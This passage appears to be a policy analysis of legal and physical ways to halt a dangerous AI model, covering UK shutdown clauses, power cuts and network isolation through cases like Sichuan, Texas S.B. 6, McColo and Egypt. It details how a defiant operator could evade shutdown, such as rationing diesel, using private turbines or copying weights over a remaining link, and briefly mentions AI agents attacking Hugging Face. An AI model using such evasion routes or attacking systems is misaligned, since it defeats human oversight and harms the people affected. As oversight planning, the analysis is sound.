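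When Smith wrote on October 24, the bill had reached its last substantial stage for amendments. She expected the following Monday to be the only real chance to examine the new clause. Neither the AI clause nor the power to give directions would have been ready for an emergency that autumn. Even after the bill passes, the clause will need further regulations and a consultation with industry, and the power will need secondary legislation to bring it into force.

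### Would closing British data centres achieve anything?

The main objection to a British off switch is that a dangerous model would still be available from abroad, or that someone would build it there. The objection is strong when the danger comes from the model's existence, because closing a site near London would not affect a copy of the weights in Virginia. A-Team Insight adds that the software controlling a system, its backups and the model itself may all be outside the country that orders a shutdown.

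In a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly, Miotti argued that the power would help against a different danger, someone using British data centres to carry out cyber-attacks. Shutting down those servers would stop the part of the attack that ran on them. The attackers might move to another country, but they would need time to find new machines, and the victims could fix their systems in the meantime. This is a good argument despite the Cabinet Office's remark, because a government can have good reason to stop an attack from its own territory even if it can't stop every attack.

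The same is true of a large training run. A developer that had spent months assembling chips in Britain could not quickly find an equivalent cluster elsewhere, so closing the site might delay the project considerably. However, the emergency test in new clause 12 handles this case worst. The objection about foreign models is a reason to expect limited results from a British power, but it doesn't show that Britain would be better off without one.

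Another objection is that the government may never know which building to close. Cloud companies can routinely move a customer's work between countries. Officials would need current information from the developer or the cloud company, and a firm that was defying them would not want to provide it. Under the Lords version, ministers could have required developers to keep this information, with exercises to show that it could be used.

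### When the operator is abroad

British officials can physically turn off servers in Britain even if the company controlling them is in another country. The company may refuse to cooperate, but its staff cannot restore the power from abroad. If the servers are outside Britain, the government has to influence the operator indirectly.

The first possibility is for a court to enforce a penalty against the operator's British bank accounts, offices and equipment. This works best on an operator with a lot to lose in Britain, and much less well on one with a small sales office there. Even a company that could afford the penalty might prefer to leave the market. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on access to American and Chinese models. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared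 with the United States. A developer that withdrew its service would satisfy an order to stop offering the model in Britain, but the model would keep running elsewhere.

Staff in Britain give the government more direct leverage if they have the right access. An engineer in London with an administrator's password might be able to stop servers on another continent, and a British court could order the company's local managers to have this done. A salesperson could not stop the servers, and jailing one to put pressure on a foreign parent company would be unjust and useless. But a company that expected a confrontation could revoke its London engineers' passwords in minutes.

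The government could try to cut off British users instead. The Online Safety Act 2023 already allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks its duties under the Act. A similar order against a dangerous AI service would stop most casual use, but determined users could get round it with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Blocking the service's public address would also do little to stop an AI agent attacking British systems, because the agent could work through other computers.

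Businesses are easier to reach. The amendments of September 4 included "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister order an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a particular supplier's product, wherever the supplier is based. If a foreign model was behaving dangerously inside Britain's electricity companies, ministers could order the companies to disconnect it without the developer's cooperation. This is probably the most useful British power against a foreign operator, but it would protect only the customers who receive the order, because the model would keep running for everyone else.

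To stop a model completely, Britain would have to ask the country where the model runs, which can act against the operator, its staff and its servers together. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Britons lost access along with everyone else. But a British request has no legal force in the United States, and American officials would need their own legal power to act on it. Existing treaties on criminal cooperation mainly help with obtaining evidence and extraditing suspects, which usually takes months. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has 24-hour contact points that can quickly arrange for a foreign company to preserve data, but they can't order it to turn off a model.

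If the host government refuses, or is itself running the system, Britain can only protect its own networks. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" and that Britain should rely less on foreign technology. His company would profit from that policy, but he is right that British officials have much more control over a model on servers in Britain than over one hosted abroad.

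### Using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Britain already has an emergency law that could support a shutdown. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. These regulations can allow officials to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, and can make it a crime to disobey an order. They could authorise officials to enter a data centre and turn off its servers, or require an electricity company to disconnect it.

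The Act defines an emergency mainly as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to the country's security. An AI system shutting down hospitals or the electricity grid would easily qualify. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, so an unreleased model that experts considered dangerous probably would not qualify on that basis alone.

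Ministers must also be satisfied that the new regulations are urgently needed and that existing law is too slow or might not be effective enough. Once the power to give directions is in force, an operator could argue that ministers should have used it first, but the argument would be weak if the operator had already refused a direction. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and a court can strike them down.

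The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, through an Order in Council. If arranging this would cause serious delay, a senior minister, such as the prime minister or a secretary of state, can make them alone. The Act imposes no waiting period, so the regulations could take effect within hours. Most of that time would go on drafting, because the regulations must describe the emergency and appoint an official to coordinate the response. If officials prepared a draft in advance, they might only have to fill in the facts.

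The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they last thirty days at most, though the government can make new ones. Thirty days is long enough to stop an attack and preserve the evidence, but not to keep a dangerous model off permanently. The regulations can set a maximum prison sentence of three months, compared with two years in the Lords version of the shutdown clause.

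It is even less certain that ministers would use the Act at all. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they relied instead on public-health law and a new Coronavirus Act. A government that used the earlier Act against an AI company would have no precedent to follow. Unless it had already imposed the duties in new clause 12, it also could not be sure that the data centre could shut down one model without cutting off its other customers.

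## Cutting the electricity: Sichuan's Bitcoin mines and the Texas large-load law

If an operator refuses to shut down an AI system, a government can turn to the operator's electricity supplier. In June 2021, officials in the Chinese province of Sichuan gave power companies two days to disconnect 26 suspected Bitcoin mines, and some of the largest mining groups lost computing power within a day. The same order would work less well on an AI data centre, which has backup batteries and generators. American officials would also struggle to find a law that allows them to give such an order.

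### Two days' notice in Sichuan

A Bitcoin mine is a building full of computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins for their owner. Mines use a lot of electricity, which was cheap in Sichuan because of hydropower from its rivers. By June 2021 several provinces had ordered mines to close as Beijing turned against the industry, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

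Sichuan's planning agency and energy bureau issued their notice on Friday, June 18. Ye and Feng's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies* reports that the provincial branch of the State Grid, the state-owned utility, had to shut down the 26 companies by Sunday. All other electricity providers had to investigate their customers, cut off any miners immediately and report the results by June 25. The planning agency tracked electricity use to check that the shutdown was happening. CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* reports that the 26 companies were in 15 counties and that the notice demanded enforcement "without any discount".

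Officials could set such a short deadline because they had prepared and didn't need the miners' cooperation. Earlier that month, the energy bureau had called in the state-owned power companies to find out how many mines they supplied and what a shutdown would cost the local hydropower business, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The order went to a state-owned utility that controlled the mines' power supply.

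Three of the five largest mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines and share the earnings, lost 10 to 22 per cent of their computing power between Friday and Saturday morning, New York time, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). Worldwide mining power roughly halved between mid-May and early July, but Sichuan accounts for only part of that fall because mines closed across China. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* repeats a claim from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that nine-tenths of the country's capacity had closed.

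Later figures suggest that the closures were less complete than they looked. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where mining takes place, put China's share of the world's mining power at 44 per cent in May 2021, zero in July and August, and about 22 per cent in September. Miners could not have built that much capacity in a month, and the Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many had carried on in secret. The estimates rely on the internet addresses that mining pools record, which miners can disguise by routing their traffic through another country.

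The easiest operators to close were the 26 companies that had cooperated with the government by registering and setting up in designated industrial zones. The Block expected the crackdown to be less effective against smaller mines that bought electricity privately from small power plants. Neighbouring Yunnan had the same problem. Fortune (2021) reported that the province's energy bureau told officials to target mines that bypassed the state grid by buying directly from power stations.

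A large AI developer resembles the registered mines in that it has a utility contract and a site too big to hide, so officials would know where to cut the power. A developer that expected a confrontation could spread its work over smaller sites or arrange a private power supply. It could also move abroad more easily than the miners could. One miner told the Global Times about scrambling to find foreign mines that would take the machines, whereas an AI developer would only have to copy its weights to chips already abroad.

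Two other differences make Sichuan an overly encouraging precedent. Mining pools publish their computing power, so anyone could see the shutdown taking effect, whereas an AI company's workload is private. And a mine that loses power loses only the income from those hours, so its owner has little reason to buy backup generators. Data centres nearly always have them because they sell continuous service.

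### Which sites Texas utilities must be able to switch off

Texas is preparing large computing sites for disconnection, though for a different reason. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial users kept running. He thought Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, could prevent a repeat.

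The main shut-off rule in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers customers that connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage used by the largest sites. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a protocol and any necessary equipment in place to curtail the customer's demand during "firm load shed". In firm load shed, the last resort before a grid collapses, the grid operator orders utilities to cut off customers who never agreed to interruptions, usually in rotating blackouts. In most of Texas, the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT).

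The Act also contains two milder measures for large sites.

| Measure | Who is covered | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off equipment | Transmission-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | Firm load shed | The utility cuts the customer's grid supply |
| Backup or curtailment | New or expanded sites of at least 75 MW whose backup can serve half their demand | Energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | The utility requires the site to run its own generators or reduce demand |
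| Paid reduction | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Anticipated emergency, with 24 hours' notice | The site stays curtailed until the emergency ends |

Utility Dive reports that the 75 MW minimum also applies to the shut-off rule, but the provision's text has no minimum size. The connection date matters more for AI, because data centres connected by the end of 2025 are exempt.

A utility could physically use this equipment to enforce a halt order, but S.B. 6 authorizes disconnection only when the grid is short of power. A utility that disconnected a paying customer at any other time because an official had called about a dangerous model could not rely on the law, and would risk a lawsuit for the customer's losses.

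However, the shut-off provision does not forbid other lawful uses of the equipment. If a judge ordered the utility to disconnect the site, the utility could open the same switch, with no new engineering. The Texas legislature could also add a few words to the rule so that it covered court-approved halt orders as well as firm load shed, using the same equipment.

The Act could also help officials plan a power cutoff, since they need to know how long a site can run without the grid. Large customers must tell their utility about on-site backup generators, and the utility must pass the information to ERCOT.

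### Federal emergency powers over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code's *§ 824a*, lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders without notice or a hearing. In wartime, or in an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes", the Secretary can order "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency.

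Officials who wanted to extend this power to an AI site would quote the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), which says the power allows almost any temporary change to the operation of the electricity system. A dangerous model might count as one of the "other causes", and an order to deliver the site's electricity to other customers would in effect cut the site off.

This reading is weak because every verb in the section is about supplying electricity. The Department of Energy's regulation, in the eCFR (the online collection of federal rules), likewise describes a power to order connection, generation or delivery. The Congressional Research Service found no order on the department's website that had told a power plant to reduce its output, which is a much smaller step than disconnecting a customer to stop its software.

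In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington narrowed the department's power under section 202(c). It struck down, by three votes to none, an order requiring a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned retirement (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The court limited section 202(c) to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response". It said the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). If an expected shortage after a plant retires is not an emergency under the Act, a dangerous AI model on a healthy grid is even less likely to be one.

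Section 215A of the same Act (*§ 824o–1* in the U.S. Code) fits one kind of AI emergency better. If the President declares in writing that a "grid security emergency" exists, the Secretary can order any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure to take whatever measures are necessary to protect or restore that infrastructure's reliability. The orders last up to 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue them if the President makes a new finding.

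A grid security emergency includes a malicious electronic act that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, the systems that keep the grid reliable. If AI agents were breaking into power companies' control systems, the Secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data centre running them. The operator's lawyers might argue that an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it has no malice. A court would probably reject that argument during an attack, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the word "malicious". The section would not apply to agents that attacked hospitals, banks or a company like Hugging Face.

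Neither section clearly authorises officials to cut off power to an AI site because its software is dangerous, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not provide that authority.

### What states and utilities can do

The power to disconnect an ordinary customer comes mainly from state law. Connecting to the grid is a federal matter, but data centres are end customers under state jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*. State rules and service contracts typically let a utility disconnect a customer for nonpayment after a warning, or for dangerous wiring without one. Federal law preserves the states' authority over the "safety, adequacy, and reliability of electric service".

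All of this concerns the safety of the electricity supply. A state commission might try to describe a dangerous AI system as an unsafe use of electricity, but a company that paid its bills and had sound equipment would have a strong counterargument. Some states may give a governor or commission wider emergency powers.

An injunction that names the utility is therefore the safest legal route in most places. It gives the utility a clear duty and a defence if the customer later sues.

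### How a federal order kept data centres running

The January 2026 orders on data centres show how fast section 202(c) can work and how different its usual purpose is from enforcing a shutdown. On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would help them call on customers' backup generators. ERCOT asked for an order two days later, and Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* at 7:34 that evening.

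The order let ERCOT tell data centres, as a last resort before or during firm load shed, to run on their own generators. This would free grid electricity for households while the data centres went on computing. Officials who copied the order in an AI emergency would leave the model running on diesel power.

ERCOT also had no plan to enforce its instructions physically. According to its *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026), ERCOT would email each customer, and the local utility did not have to act if the customer ignored the message. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued during a May heatwave, was a little firmer. It applied to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., and allowed PJM to call on utilities to help carry it out. The Congressional Research Service counted seven more orders of this type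 that summer but could not determine how often anyone had used the generators.

### What happens after the switch opens

A data centre's servers don't lose power when the grid supply is cut. Its batteries only have to last until its diesel generators start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, whose stored energy keeps the electricity flowing while a clutch connects the diesel engine.

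About 60 data centres in Virginia demonstrated this on the evening of July 10, 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reports in its *Incident Review* that a protective device failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

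About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utilities had disconnected none of them. Many of these controls count disturbances and, after three within a minute, keep the site off the grid until a person reconnects it, so about 1,260 MW of the demand stayed off for hours.

From the grid's side, this looked much like what officials would want from a power cut, but inside the buildings the computers kept running as intended. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in such a transfer "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

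After that, fuel limits how long a site can run. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40 per cent of it into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kilowatt-hours. A site that uses 100 MW, including its cooling, needs 100,000 kilowatt-hours every hour, so it burns 25,000 litres an hour. If its tanks hold 1.2 million litres, it can run for 48 hours.

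A defiant operator could stretch this by switching off everything except the model it wanted to protect.

| Demand kept running | Diesel per hour | How long 1.2 million litres last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 25,000 litres | 48 hours |
| 50 MW | 12,500 litres | 96 hours |
| 20 MW | 5,000 litres | 10 days |

Fuel deliveries could extend these times indefinitely. A large road tanker carries about 35,000 litres, so the full site would need a delivery roughly every 84 minutes, which would be hard for police to miss. At 20 MW, one tanker every seven hours would be enough. An injunction could apply to a fuel company that knowingly helped the operator defy the court, but officials would have to identify the supplier and serve it with the order.

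In the hypothetical case at the start, officials spent six hours finding a law and issuing the order. If the utility then disconnected the site at once and the site kept running at full power for another 48 hours, the model would stop after 54 hours. That is faster than the 78.5 hours of waiting for a court, but far slower than the 7.5 hours under the British proposal.

Cutting the power could still be worthwhile, because it sets a deadline the operator can't appeal. It would do the most damage to a long training run, which needs nearly all of a site's chips for weeks. An operator rationing its diesel would have to abandon the run.

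### Sites with their own gas turbines

A site that generates its own electricity all the time doesn't face that deadline. Some AI companies have built gas-fired power plants next to their data centres because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. A pipeline supplies the turbines continuously, so there is no fuel tank to run dry, and disconnecting the site from the grid might have no effect.

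The AI company xAI built dozens of gas turbines to power a data centre in Mississippi, according to a Clean Air Act lawsuit by the civil-rights organisation NAACP. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Security*, discuss the Justice Department's unusual decision to intervene on the company's side. The department argued that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security because the military relied on xAI's Grok model.

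If the government wanted to halt a model at that site, xAI's lawyers could quote this argument back to it. Officials would also have to move the military's work elsewhere before cutting the power.

Cutting off the gas raises the same legal problem as cutting off the electricity. A provision of the U.S. Code lets the President forbid a power plant to burn natural gas, but only during a declared gas emergency and only if the plant can burn petroleum products instead. Its purpose is to save gas by making plants switch fuels, so a data centre under such an order could lawfully keep running on oil.

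S.B. 6 gives Texas a little more control over private supply. When a large new customer connects directly to an existing power plant, the state can require the customer to use less power during certain events. But the rule covers only plants that were already registered in September 2025, so it doesn't apply to turbines that an AI company builds for itself.

### Harm to other customers and to the grid

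A utility's switch usually controls a whole site. If the dangerous model uses 20 MW of a 100 MW data centre, disconnecting the site also cuts grid power to 80 MW of other customers' work. Backup generators keep both the model and the other customers' work running at first. As the fuel runs down, the operator decides who loses power, and an operator that is already defying the government may well cut off its other customers before the model.

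Officials could reduce the harm by warning those customers to move their work while the generators are running. To do this, they would need a list of the building's customers, which the operator may refuse to provide. The federal orders on backup generators exempt hospitals, emergency call centres and similar facilities, but do not make clear whether a commercial data centre that stores a hospital's records is also exempt. Anyone drafting a power-cut order would have to settle that question beforehand.

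Suddenly losing a large user can also disturb the grid. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, so when that demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise until operators correct them. In the July 2024 event, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal. NERC found that neither reached a dangerous level, although the headline of Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* makes the event sound like a near-disaster.

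A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a line failed in northern Virginia. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the resulting jump in voltage caused a second group to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by nearly 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring the system back within its limits.

Disconnecting one 100 MW site would remove about 0.1 per cent of PJM's demand that morning, too little to disturb the grid. Disconnecting a whole cluster of data centres at once could cause an event as large as the one in July, or larger. A utility can avoid most of the danger by disconnecting sites in stages and warning the grid operator, so that power plants reduce their output to match. The shutdown would then take minutes longer, and officials would have to trust more people with the plan before the AI operator learned of it.

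Regulators are now collecting information that would make such a plan easier to draw up. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write binding standards for large computing sites, with the first batch due by December 31. NERC's draft criteria would register sites with connected demand of 20 MW or more, according to Power Magazine. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect data centres' backup settings and reconnection rates. The reconnection rates also matter after a halt, because a large site that returns to the grid without warning can push demand above supply.

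## Cutting the network: McColo in 2008 and Egypt in 2011

Carriers, the companies that link a site to the rest of the internet, can disconnect an AI site in minutes without the operator's consent, though this would not stop the computers inside. Backup generators can keep the site running for days after a power cut, but they can't replace its internet connection. In November 2008 two carriers disconnected McColo, an American hosting company whose customers included spammers, and the world's spam fell sharply the same day. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country went offline.

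### How a data centre reaches the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that pass data to one another. A data centre's network has blocks of numerical addresses and announces to its carriers that it can deliver data to those addresses. The carriers pass the announcement on, and routers (the machines that direct traffic) all over the world soon use it to direct data to those addresses. Engineers call these announcements routes, and networks exchange them through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP.

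A carrier withdraws a route by telling neighbouring networks to delete it. If no other carrier announces the same addresses, routers elsewhere have no path to the site and discard data addressed to it. The site may still be able to send data out, but it gets no replies, which breaks nearly all communication. A carrier can also switch off the port that the site's cable plugs into.

### Two carriers disconnect McColo

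McColo kept its servers in San Jose, California, but the people controlling it were in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Criminals used the servers to run botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers. These computers sent spam from homes and offices around the world on instructions from the servers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* says the disconnection took the controllers of six major botnets offline.

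Washington Post journalist Brian Krebs spent four months gathering evidence from security companies, then took it to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric (Claburn, 2008, *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*). Both carriers cut McColo off on November 11. A manager at the email-security firm IronPort saw the connection close at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time and spam drop immediately, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*.

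IronPort measured a 41 per cent fall in spam, from a daily average of 190 billion messages in October to a rate of 112 billion. Claburn reports a 60 per cent fall, from 30.1 spam messages a second in the previous month to 11.9 in the day after the cut. Spamhaus also saw a fall of about 60 per cent, although other reported figures ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus suspected that the lowest figures came from companies that counted only the spam left after their filters had blocked known senders.

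The two companies did not need a government order to cut off McColo. A carrier can usually end service to a customer who breaks its terms of use, and *Providers Unplug Web Host, Spam Plummets* (Miller, 2008) reports that the companies acted after Krebs contacted them. But Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for several years before that. Carriers would probably be even more reluctant to drop a large AI company, which pays well and can afford to sue for breach of contract, unless a legal order protected them.

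McColo got back online on Saturday, November 15, when a bandwidth reseller connected it to the European carrier Telia, which had equipment in San Jose. The botnets sent spam again until Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later.

The controllers also moved some of their work to servers in Russia, and by the spring of 2009 spam was back near its earlier level. Many had already moved from another American host that lost its connections shortly before McColo did. Spamhaus thought cutting off McColo had probably also set back criminal investigations of its customers.

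### Egypt withdraws its routes

Large protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on January 25, 2011. Two days later, at 22:34 Universal Time, the monitoring company Renesys saw about 3,500 routes to Egyptian networks disappear almost simultaneously, according to its post copied in *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*. The archive in RIPE NCC's *Egypt Network Outage* shows unusual activity from 20:30 and a huge spike after 22:00, so most of the withdrawal took minutes, and all of it took a few hours at most.

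Egypt's four big providers went offline together, along with the banks, schools, embassies and government offices that relied on them. Researchers disagree about how the government cut them off. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011), an article in the Texas Law Review, contrasts Renesys' view that officials probably contacted each provider with a Wired report that somebody switched off a breaker at a central exchange in Cairo. If Renesys was right, the government still depended on the providers to obey.

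One provider, Noor, stayed online. According to Schneider's *Egypt has left the internet*, it was one of four companies connecting the Egyptian stock exchange. The exchange's website stayed up until January 31, when Noor's routes also disappeared, as Eubanks (2011) noted on a mailing list for network engineers. Fibre-optic cables that cross Egypt between Europe and Asia kept working throughout the first night, because withdrawing the country's own routes does not affect traffic passing through.

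Renesys' Cowie (2011) confirmed in *Re: Connectivity status for Egypt* that routes began to return at 09:29 on February 2. About 2,500 were back within two hours. The shutdown had lasted five days and eleven hours. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day, excluding knock-on losses in other businesses.

### Finding every link to a large AI site

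McColo had two carriers, but a large AI data centre often buys service from several, over cables that enter the building at different points, so that one accident can't take it offline. Private fibre may also connect it to its owner's other data centres. If only the site's public routes were withdrawn, users' requests could enter the owner's network in another state and reach the building over that fibre, much as foreign traffic kept crossing Egypt.

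Officials therefore need a list of the data centre's physical connections, including any mobile or satellite link that staff keep for emergencies. The data centre's owner has the best records but won't want to share them if it is defying the government. Carriers can identify their own cables, and inspectors can trace the rest at the building.

Leaving one slow link open may do little harm where ordinary users are concerned, since it could serve only a fraction of them. It matters more if the operator wants to copy the model's weights to another site. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the operator can use the whole link.

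| Link left open | Speed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Large fibre connection | 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Office broadband line | 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| Satellite terminal | 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |

The few hours that McColo spent back online would be enough for the first and possibly the second. Officials also have to cut the fast links at the same time and without warning, because an operator that saw one carrier disconnect could copy everything through another before officials had finished calling the carriers.

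Public routing tables aren't enough to confirm that a site has been cut off, so engineers would have to test whether data still gets through. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) describes two nationwide shutdowns that year, one lasting 86 days. Iran's network authority left the country's routes in place and had its routers silently discard the traffic, so monitors that only tracked routes missed both shutdowns. The opposite mistake is possible at an AI site with private fibre, which may stay connected after its public routes vanish.

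### Section 706 of the Communications Act

An American president who wanted to order such a cut would probably look first at section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606, "War powers of President"), which contains two separate powers to close communications.

| | Subsection (c) | Subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| What the President must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
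| What the President can close | Radio stations and some devices that could aid navigation | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| Time limit | None in the section | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress decides |

Subsection (d) covers the fibre serving a data centre, because the Act's definition of wire communication includes cables and similar connections. But if an American company refused to halt a dangerous model, the emergency would fall only under subsection (c), which mainly covers radio. Officials would need another law to cut the fibre, after which subsection (c) could help them close a satellite or mobile link.

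A president might try to interpret either half broadly. The Act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency", as a retired telecommunications lawyer complains in *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025). A president could plausibly proclaim a threat of war if a foreign government were using the model to attack American power stations, but not over an ordinary dispute with a developer.

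The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* considers using subsection (c) to shut down the computers themselves. Because electronic equipment emits radiation, the definition of a "device" might cover most servers and data centres that run AI. But the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The institute is unsure that courts would accept this reading and thinks the government is unlikely to try it.

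Lawyers also disagree about whether section 706 covers the internet. Senator Joseph Lieberman said in 2010 that it "arguably" let the President shut down much of the nation's communications (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*). Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* says the answer depends on how much authority the Federal Communications Commission has over the internet. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband falls outside the commission's main powers over telephone companies. The ruling favours a narrow reading of section 706, but subsection (d), which lets the President close wire facilities, does not mention whether the commission regulates the traffic on them.

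According to Opderbeck's *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012), Lieberman's committee believed the President could shut down a network but doubted that the law allowed milder measures, such as blocking one kind of malicious traffic. That doubt matters less for an AI site, because the power to close "any facility" seems to include the cables to a single building. An order to filter out one model's traffic while leaving other customers connected would be harder to justify.

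JURIST and the Institute for Law & AI both say that no president has used the powers they discuss. But the notes in the US Code list an executive order on the use and control of radio stations from December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942. The notes list no use of section 706 against the internet.

A company that wilfully disobeyed an order would face a fine of at most $5,000, though an individual could also go to jail for a year. The President's power to "cause the closing" of a facility and the removal of its equipment is more useful, because officials can use it without waiting for a carrier to cooperate.

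Congress has considered narrower and clearer powers but has not enacted them. A 2009 bill would have let the President order the disconnection of critical infrastructure networks for national security. Lieberman presented his bill as a precise replacement for the blunt powers of section 706. It would have required the least disruptive measure possible, but it never reached a vote on the Senate floor. In *Building Cyber Walls*, West (2021), a US Army lawyer at Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, still considered existing law wholly inadequate for isolating computers or parts of a network during a massive cyber-attack.

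Another proposal would restrict section 706. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, explains that a shutdown order would lapse 48 hours after the President notified Congress unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it. The government would also have to compensate providers and their customers. Two days would be long enough to isolate an AI site while the Justice Department asked a judge for an order.

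### A court order to carriers and data centres

Seven months after McColo went offline, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a restraining order to take another San Jose host offline. The FTC said that Pricewert, which traded as 3FN, rented servers to criminals and helped them run botnets. A federal judge granted the order on June 2, 2009, and 3FN lost its connection the same day, as Claburn (2009) reported in *FTC Shuts Down 'Worst ISP In U.S.'*. The agency had received its information only weeks earlier, according to Menn (2009) in *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider*.

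Much of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) would suit an AI site. It required carriers to cut 3FN's connectivity immediately and suspend its addresses. Data centres had to disconnect 3FN's servers from the internet "and all other networks", a phrase that would cover private fibre. They also had to secure the area and cancel the company's entry passes. The order forbade them to warn 3FN and let FTC agents enter the buildings to check compliance.

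The judge anticipated that a carrier might call itself a mere supplier. Under the order, any carrier or data centre that knew of the order and kept serving 3FN counted as acting together with 3FN, and so risked contempt. The carriers complied, so the case offers little guidance on whether that definition would survive a challenge from a company that was only continuing its normal service.

3FN's shutdown became permanent in May 2010. According to the FTC (2010), a court-appointed receiver was to sell the company's seized servers, and 3FN had to give up $1.08 million.

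The government would find it harder to persuade a judge to treat an AI developer this way. The FTC had records of chats in which senior staff discussed botnets with criminals, and 3FN's owners were abroad and hidden behind shell companies. An American developer has offices, lawyers and customers who do legitimate work. The FTC sued 3FN under its power to stop unfair business practices, which can cover harm that is likely as well as harm that has happened. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court might accept that releasing a model without proper safety measures is unfair, but this would be a new use of the law.

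In the hypothetical case at the start, officials took six hours to find a law and issue an order. If the law let them direct the order to the carriers, and the carriers took an hour to comply, users would lose access after seven hours. The operator's refusal would not delay this, but the model would still be running.

### What keeps running inside

Isolation works best against a system that is causing harm over the network. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had all been running in one known building, cutting its network links would have ended their part of the attack, even if nobody could stop the agents themselves. Programs they had already planted on other computers might have continued it. But officials would not have known which building to isolate until OpenAI traced the attack.

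A developer training a model in a single building could finish the run offline, if the data was already there, and carry the weights out on a disk. A run spread over several buildings is more vulnerable because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Cutting the private fibre between sites would halt the run or force the developer to restart it on fewer chips. It would not affect copies of the model elsewhere.

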